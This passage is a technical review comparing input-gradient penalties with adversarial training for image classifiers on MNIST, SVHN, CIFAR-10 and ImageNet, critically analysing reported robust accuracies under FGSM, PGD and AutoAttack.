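Robust accuracy roughly doubled for all three models as the penalty weight λ rose from 0.1 to 50, while clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.4%. Model A's robust accuracy did not improve beyond λ = 10. Model B's best robust accuracy was still below the 10% expected from random guessing. The comparison starts at λ = 0.1 rather than λ = 0, so it doesn't measure what the penalty adds to ordinary training.

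The standard deviations are large. For model C at λ = 50, individual runs probably ranged from about 15% to 45%, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. Model C's average improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the 16-point gap between the smallest and largest λ is about three times its standard error.

Seck and colleagues then added the penalty to adversarial training with FGSM images. To save time they used the penalty on the summed outputs, in which opposite slopes cancel, so these runs do not test the penalty they had proposed. With λ = 10 and a budget of 0.3, accuracy under FGSM rose from 95.7% to 97.6% for model A and from 95.5% to 96.6% for model C, but fell from 98.7% to 97.8% for model B. At budgets from 0.05 to 0.2 the penalty changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

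For model C they also varied λ at a budget of 0.3:

| λ | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 95.5% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 94.7% |

The best value of λ cut the error from 4.5% to 2.7%, and λ = 1000 was worse than no penalty. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because the limit was 150 epochs in this experiment instead of 100, but the figures for λ = 0 and λ = 10 are identical to those from the 100-epoch experiment.

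All these networks were trained and tested against the same single-step attack, FGSM. A network can learn to resist that one step but still be easy to fool with several smaller ones, so 97% accuracy under FGSM is not evidence of 97% robust accuracy.

### What one step misses

Undefended networks can also do well under FGSM. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. It kept 76.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under five-step PGD. The undefended network of Yu and colleagues kept 7.3% under FGSM at the same budget. Architecture and training details alone can thus change FGSM accuracy by about 70 points, more than the 22 points model A gained from a larger λ.

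A single-step attack can also hide real differences in robustness. On SVHN, with a budget of 8/255, Chan and colleagues measured 64.4% accuracy under FGSM for an undefended network and 67.2% for one trained with their method. Under 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 2.0% and 26.8%. Their method shapes the input gradient instead of shrinking it. A second network learns to tell input gradients from training images, and the classifier learns to produce gradients that the second network mistakes for images.

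On MNIST, Chan and colleagues' method reached 98.1% under 40-step PGD at 0.3, only 0.7 points below its clean accuracy. A transfer or gradient-free attack is needed to confirm this result, but they ran transfer attacks only on CIFAR-10, and compared their method with double backpropagation only there. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) used the same PGD setting on MNIST, which is much harder than the attacks first used to test the penalty.

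### Tests with several steps

Yu and colleagues tested the loss-gradient penalty against an iterative attack that takes ten steps of 0.05 and is essentially PGD without a random start. They ran the attack once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a margin loss on the logits. They also trained a network with their own margin penalty, which penalises the input gradient of the largest wrong logit minus the true logit. Clean accuracy was 99.1% without a defence, 99.2% with the loss-gradient penalty and 98.4% with the margin penalty. The table gives accuracy under attack.

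| Training | Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | FGSM | 72.7% | 28.1% | 7.3% |
| Undefended | Ten steps, cross-entropy | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | FGSM | 91.7% | 60.4% | 18.3% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | Ten steps, cross-entropy | 87.9% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | Ten steps, margin loss | 88.1% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Margin penalty | FGSM | 91.6% | 68.5% | 28.2% |
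| Margin penalty | Ten steps, cross-entropy | 90.0% | 52.6% | 5.9% |
| Margin penalty | Ten steps, margin loss | 92.2% | 69.4% | 32.4% |

At 0.1, the loss-gradient penalty raises accuracy under the ten-step attack from 22.5% to 87.9% without lowering clean accuracy. At 0.2, accuracy under FGSM overstates the robustness by 40 points. Accuracy on this network is almost identical under the two ten-step attacks, so a saturated softmax was not protecting it.

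The margin penalty does better at 0.2 and 0.3, which supports the argument for penalizing logits. But Yu and colleagues overstate the result when they call their networks "near-immune" and quote 32.4% accuracy at 0.3 under the margin attack. The cross-entropy attack leaves 5.9%, so robust accuracy is at most that. The margin attack must have been failing, because a single FGSM step lowered accuracy further, to 28.2%. The margin attack may have failed because it follows the gradient that the margin penalty shrinks.

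Their transfer tests support what Ross and Doshi-Velez found about the choice of source network. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the network with the loss-gradient penalty kept 66.6% accuracy on ten-step adversarial images made for an undefended network. On images made for a separately trained copy of itself, its accuracy was 0.0%, the same as under white-box attack. Choosing λ by accuracy on adversarial images made for undefended networks could therefore select a network with no robustness at that perturbation size.

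In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) tested a squared l2 penalty on the loss gradient, using a larger network with nine hidden layers and a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125. They chose the λ that gave the highest white-box accuracy without compromising clean accuracy. All the networks below were 99.4% or 99.5% accurate on clean images. The PGD attack used ten steps.

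| Training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.1% | 44.8% |
| Weight decay | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty (λ = 5) | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 98.8% | 98.3% |

The 90.0% is close to the 87.9% that Yu and colleagues measured at 0.1, although the networks and the ways of setting λ differ. The penalty removes most of the errors that PGD causes in an undefended network, but it leaves about six times as many errors as adversarial training with PGD (10.0% against 1.7%). Roth and colleagues also tried weighting the penalty towards the directions that typical attacks use, but this made little difference on MNIST (89.5% accuracy under PGD).

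Ten attack steps without many restarts is a weak test by current standards, and all these experiments predate AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower. The result at 0.3 also doesn't show that the method always fails there, because Yu and colleagues attacked the same network at all three budgets, and one trained with a larger λ might keep some accuracy at 0.3. But the penalty would still have to control the loss far from the training image using only the slope at that image, and on MNIST a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white.

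### Eleven people judge the altered digits

Robust accuracy counts every changed prediction as an error, even if the altered image now looks like the new digit. Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that such images were common when they attacked penalized networks with two targeted methods. One was an iterated version of FGSM that steps towards a chosen wrong digit. The other was the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the one or two pixels that most raise the probability of the chosen digit and lower those of the other digits.

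Ross and Doshi-Velez asked 11 people to judge adversarial images. Each person saw 30, one for every combination of ten starting digits and three networks (undefended, distilled and penalized). The MNIST images came from JSMA and the SVHN images from ten steps of the iterated attack, and every image had fooled its network into predicting the target digit. Without knowing the original label, people named the most and second most plausible digits, or answered that none was plausible. They counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the person named the target digit as either choice or found the image unrecognizable.

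| Judgement | Undefended | Distilled | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

In written comments on the MNIST images, participants called many of the penalized network's examples "actually fairly convincing", and thought that spurious noise was enough to fool the other two networks. The measured results agree with these comments but rest on few judgements. The percentages are consistent with 50 to 60 judgements per cell, so 2.0% is probably one judgement and 16.4% is probably nine. For the difference between penalized and undefended networks in unreasonable mistakes, the p-values were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting mistakes on unrecognizable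 images as reasonable also favours any network whose attacker has to make the image unrecognizable to fool it.

The penalized networks in the study used the certainty-sensitivity penalty, and all the networks trained for only four epochs. The study left out adversarial training, so it can't show whether plausible mistakes are specific to the penalty or common among robust networks. JSMA limits how many pixels change, not how much each one changes, so the results also don't show how many errors at an l-infinity budget of 0.3 come from images whose digit has actually changed. For about five in six of the MNIST images that fooled the penalized network, people did not consider the predicted digit the most plausible.

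## Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Against small attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an input-gradient penalty gives almost as much robustness as adversarial training, but it falls behind as the attack budget grows. At 2/255 the gap in robust accuracy is one to two percentage points on both. At 4/255 on ImageNet it is 4.5 points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 one study measured a gap of 2.5 points and another 12.7. Most of the evidence comes from three papers, two from 2019 and one from 2024. They used different networks and attacks of different strength, so the differences within each paper are more reliable than the absolute accuracies. All budgets are l-infinity unless the text gives another norm.

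### Equal trade-offs at a small budget

For the small CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also plotted clean accuracy against vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change, including changes from one wrong class to another. At an attack budget of about 1.3/255, the curves for the l1 and l2 penalties, single-step adversarial training and training on seven-step PGD nearly coincided, so at a given clean accuracy, a penalized network was about as hard to fool as one trained on attacks that take much more computation.

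This comparison with multi-step adversarial training is the most favourable to the penalty, but its perturbation budget is only a sixth of 8/255. For perturbations this small, all these methods minimize nearly the same objective, as shown earlier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the experiment to check that first-order approximation, not to recommend a defence.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017, penalizes the squared l2 norm of the difference between the logit gradients of every pair of classes. At high strengths it gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the loss-gradient penalties. A likely reason is that it treats all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes alike, while the loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty therefore restricts the network even between classes that it is unlikely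 to confuse for a given image. This is evidence for penalizing the loss gradient rather than the logit gradients, though only at a small budget.

### Larger gradients on test images than on training images

A gradient penalty acts on the training images, and the gradients on new images can be much larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used PGD training of varying strength on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels per side, and tracked the average l1 norm of the input gradient during training. After about 50 epochs, the norm on the training images fell steadily and no longer depended on image size, even without regularization. On the test images, the norm rose and kept the dependence on image size described earlier unless the regularization was very strong. These networks were not trained with a gradient penalty, but the two methods act so similarly for small perturbations that penalized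 networks probably have the same problem.

Part of the gap follows from the factor 1 − pₜ in the loss gradient, where pₜ is the probability of the true class. If the average slope between logits is 20 everywhere, a training image with pₜ = 0.99 has a gradient norm of 0.2, and a test image that the network confidently misclassifies, with pₜ = 0.01, has a norm of 19.8. If one test image in ten is misclassified this way and the rest resemble the training images, the test average is 2.2, eleven times the training average, although the penalty in the training log would look small throughout.

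On the 256-pixel images, with little or no regularization, test error fell until the end of training, but test cross-entropy began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping at the lowest test cross-entropy reduced clean accuracy somewhat but made the network considerably more robust. Choosing the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy will therefore tend to select a vulnerable network.

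Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried to improve robustness by changing the network's architecture. They trained 20 networks for each of three ways of shrinking the feature maps: strided convolutions (which skip positions), max-pooling and average-pooling. Clean accuracy was very similar across the three, and the average-pooling networks were the most robust. The gain was smaller than their theory predicted because training raised the gradients of these networks to about ten times their initial size.

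Shrinking the images would also lower the gradient norm, but it discards useful detail. On about 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into 12 classes, PGD training reached a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at 256×256 pixels than on smaller copies of the images.

### ReLU networks in 2019

Finlay and Oberman trained ResNeXt-34, a residual network with ReLU neurons, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with the combination of four attacks described earlier. The table shows accuracies calculated from their error rates.

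| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| 7-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| 7-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

At 8/255, the network adversarially trained for that budget kept 54.0% accuracy and the better penalized network kept 41.3%, a gap of 12.7 points. Finlay and Oberman understate this gap when they write that adversarial training is more robust than their best models by "about 5%" at both budgets. At 8/255, their figure fits only the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which leads the better penalized network by 4.8 points.

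The network trained at 2/255 did better than the penalized network in all three columns. Its lead of 1.7 points at 2/255 is about one standard error for 1,000 images, so it may be chance, but its lead at 8/255 is about two standard errors and its clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher. The penalty's remaining advantage was that training took about half as long. Compared with the network trained at 8/255, the penalized network did better on clean images and at 2/255 but worse at 8/255.

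Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 11.7 points. Finlay and Oberman tried no larger value, so the penalty may be able to exceed 41.3%. However, all the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high. Mądry and colleagues' own network, trained at 8/255 with the same kind of attack, reached only 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The architectures differ, but Finlay and Oberman's attacks may also have been weaker.

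Under l2 attacks, the best l2-penalized network (λ = 1) took a larger average change to fool than the network adversarially trained at 8/255 (0.81 against 0.74). However, the penalized network's clean accuracy was only 79.7%, and the adversarial training had used l-infinity attacks, which puts the adversarially trained network at a disadvantage in an l2 test. With λ = 0.1, the penalized network took an average change of 0.63 to fool and had 92.0% clean accuracy. Adversarial training at 2/255 did slightly better on both, with 0.66 and 93.8%.

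Gradient-penalized networks trail specialized methods by a similar margin in certified accuracy. At an l2 distance of 0.5, randomized smoothing certified 37% of test images for the network with the stronger l2 penalty, 43% for Cohen and colleagues' network, trained on noisy images, and 57% for Salman and colleagues' network, trained on adversarially perturbed noisy images. At a distance of 1.0, the figures were 10%, 23% and 38%. A classifier that always predicts the same class also gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so the penalized network had no useful certificate at that distance.

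Finlay and Oberman's squared l2 penalty on ImageNet helped mainly at 2/255. With λ = 1, their ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of only 4.1% at 8/255, and its clean top-5 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. The average l2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.55 to 1.75, but a perturbation of 1.75 spread evenly over all 150,528 input values changes each by only about 1.2/255. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison, so these results show that the penalty works at that scale but not how well it compares with adversarial training.

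### A transformer under AutoAttack in 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the missing comparison. They trained the base-size Swin Transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the l1 penalty described earlier, starting from a normally trained network and raising the penalty's weight linearly over the first five epochs. The baseline was 3-step adversarial training at 4/255, using the then state-of-the-art recipe. The penalized network used the same recipe with half the learning rate, a higher warm-up rate and slightly larger batches. The table gives top-1 accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

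| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| 3-step adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The baseline was adversarially trained only at 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained for a smaller budget might do better at 1/255 and 2/255. Finlay and Oberman's results also suggest this, since their network trained at 2/255 beat the one trained at 8/255 by six points when both were tested at 2/255. For budgets above 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps, and the gap stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

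At clean images, the two robust networks have the same average l2 gradient norm, 0.31, and similar average curvatures, 0.79 and 0.75. Along the path from a clean image to its attacked version, however, the loss, gradient norm and curvature all rise faster in the penalized network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within the budget. The average squared error was 0.0000186 for the penalized network, 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one and 0.00355 for the ordinary one.

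These measurements show that Papernot and colleagues' objection to the penalty was correct but, at this budget, less damaging than it sounds. The penalty reduced the departure from a straight line by a factor of about 190 without training on any perturbed images, and the remaining difference is associated with a loss of 4.5 points of robust accuracy.

The usual checks found no gradient masking. The penalized network was 63.6% accurate on adversarial images transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% accurate under white-box PGD, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected without masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks lowered it by 0.08 points.

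They also compared the penalty with single-step adversarial training from a random start, which suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57 it was 52% accurate against FGSM but less than 10% accurate against 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, at epoch 43, it had been only 0.8 points less robust than the penalized network under ten-step PGD. The penalty's main advantage was therefore that it didn't collapse. Monitoring PGD accuracy and stopping single-step training before the collapse could give almost the same robustness with less computation.

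Penalizing the gradient at perturbed images had little effect on robust accuracy. Ten more epochs with the penalty at images with Gaussian noise raised AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 from 51.7% to 52.0%. One more epoch with the penalty at attacked images raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Seck and colleagues had expected the most from combining the penalty with adversarial training. The gain here was small, though one epoch is a short test.

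### How much depends on the activation function

In the comparison of activations mentioned earlier, the same penalty nearly ruined the ReLU network's performance. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU neurons with GeLU or SiLU (another smooth activation) and fine-tuned it for three epochs to recover its accuracy. They also fine-tuned the ReLU version for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the penalty or 3-step adversarial training, keeping batch normalization in evaluation mode, which also removed the coupling between images. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

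| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With either smooth activation, the penalized network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one, but its robust accuracy was about three percentage points lower. With ReLU, training failed, and clean accuracy was only 16.9%.

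The penalty may still work with ReLU in other settings. All three networks had the same penalty weight, and a smaller one might have left the ReLU network trainable. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks trained well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though with finite differences and other penalty weights. Even so, the ReLU result may explain why earlier comparisons on ImageNet were discouraging, and a smooth activation is the better choice with this penalty.

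### CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, for 300 epochs. The penalized network had 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was therefore 2.5 points lower, a far smaller gap than Finlay and Oberman's 12.7 points, while its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher.

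The baseline was weak, however. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network reached 83.7% on clean images, 14 points more than the baseline. Even the ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18 reached only 89.4%, against 95.6% for their undefended ResNeXt-34. The results table also gives the adversarial training budget as 4/255, half the budget of the attack. That may be an error carried over from the ImageNet experiments, because training at 4/255 should reduce clean accuracy by less than this. If the label is right, the baseline was trained for the wrong budget and the true gap is larger.

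Under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, the same networks reached 46.7% accuracy with the penalty and 48.9% with adversarial training, both about seven points higher than under AutoAttack. Finlay and Oberman did not have AutoAttack, and their results might fall by a similar amount under it.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) prevents catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training by changing the norm of the attack step, without adding random noise. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 79.8% clean accuracy and, at 8/255, 42.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.3% under 50-step PGD. The penalized PreActResNet-18 is 2.8 points less robust, but it is also a much smaller network, which could account for all of that difference, so the comparison doesn't favour either method. The result does show that single-step training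 can avoid catastrophic overfitting, which weakens the case for the penalty as a stable alternative.

### Penalties on the direction of the gradient

Some defences penalize the direction of the input gradient instead of its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks follow the edges of objects, so they trained a Swin Transformer to align the gradient of a class logit with a map of the image's edges, with no penalty on the gradient's norm. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 51.6% under the same attack for the norm penalty and 0% for ordinary training. When they aligned the loss gradient instead, training never converged. Aligning the absolute values of the gradient gave maps that looked like edges, but the network wasn't robust because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring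 pixels.

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, train a small CIFAR-10 network so that the loss gradient points in the same direction as the image, and they do the same for the features of the next layers. They argue that a change perpendicular to the image then has no first-order effect on the loss. But an l-infinity attacker can also change the image in other directions, and can still raise the loss, to first order, by ε times the l1 norm of the gradient, whatever the gradient's direction. Strong evidence from attacks is therefore needed to show that the method works.

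Its results point to gradient masking instead. The table gives accuracy on images that all the compared networks classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

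For the adversarially trained network, PGD and targeted Auto-PGD gave similar accuracies. DeepDefense's accuracy fell from 74.6% under PGD to 19.4% under targeted Auto-PGD, below that of adversarial training. The lower figure is an upper bound on its robust accuracy in this test. A gradient-free attack also lowered its accuracy more than PGD did. The AutoAttack row can't be right, because AutoAttack includes targeted Auto-PGD, which fooled the undefended network on every image. That network's 86.3% accuracy under AutoAttack means that AutoAttack either failed or ran with a much smaller budget.

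Lin and colleagues also found a gap between training and test images, similar to the one Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in 2019. The cosine between gradient and image in the first layer, where 1 means perfect alignment, was about 0.94 on training images and 0.54 on test images.

### Reference scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It lists a robust accuracy of 59.5% for Carmon2019Unlabeled, a 2019 model that its software package uses as an example. *Initial Query*, a test prompt for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the leaderboard that probably dates from 2024. The top entry in that copy, a very large residual network trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, had 93.3% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy.

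The record has risen since that entry. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also from 2024, made 2,629 errors, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Later models may have passed it.

The penalized CIFAR-10 networks are more than 30 points below these scores. Much of that gap is because they were small and trained without extra images, so it doesn't show how the penalty compares with adversarial training. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255 for the large adversarially trained Swin Transformer and 51.6% for their penalized base-size network.

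In the final table, rows with the same letter come from the same study and share a network, a data set and an attack, so differences in their scores reflect the training method. Rows with different letters differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Rows with a dash give reference scores for other networks under the same attack and budget as group B. For the unsquared l1 penalties, λ is the penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy, given as a multiple of the budget ε. "Four attacks" means Finlay and Oberman's combination of attacks. Group E reports top-5 accuracy.

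| Group | Data and network | Training | λ | Attack | Budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | Squared l1 penalty | 1 | Four attacks | 8/255 | 91.0% | 41.3% |
| A | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | Adversarial training at 2/255 | none | Four attacks | 8/255 | 93.8% | 46.1% |
| A | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | Adversarial training at 8/255 | none | Four attacks | 8/255 | 83.7% | 54.0% |
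| B | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | l1 penalty | 1.5ε | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 77.7% | 39.6% |
| B | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 3-step adversarial training | none | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 69.8% | 42.1% |
| – | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Single-step adversarial training (2025) | none | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
| – | CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | Leaderboard entry with synthetic images (2023) | none | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
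| C | ImageNet, Swin base | l1 penalty | 1.5ε | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| C | ImageNet, Swin base | l1 penalty, 30 more epochs | 2.3ε | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 76.2% | 52.5% |
| C | ImageNet, Swin base | 3-step adversarial training | none | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| D | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with GeLU | l1 penalty | 1.0ε | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| D | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with GeLU | 3-step adversarial training | none | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 59.3% | 32.6% |
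| E | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ReLU | Undefended | none | Four attacks | 2/255 | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| E | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ReLU | Squared l2 penalty | 1 | Four attacks | 2/255 | 89.7% | 47.2% |
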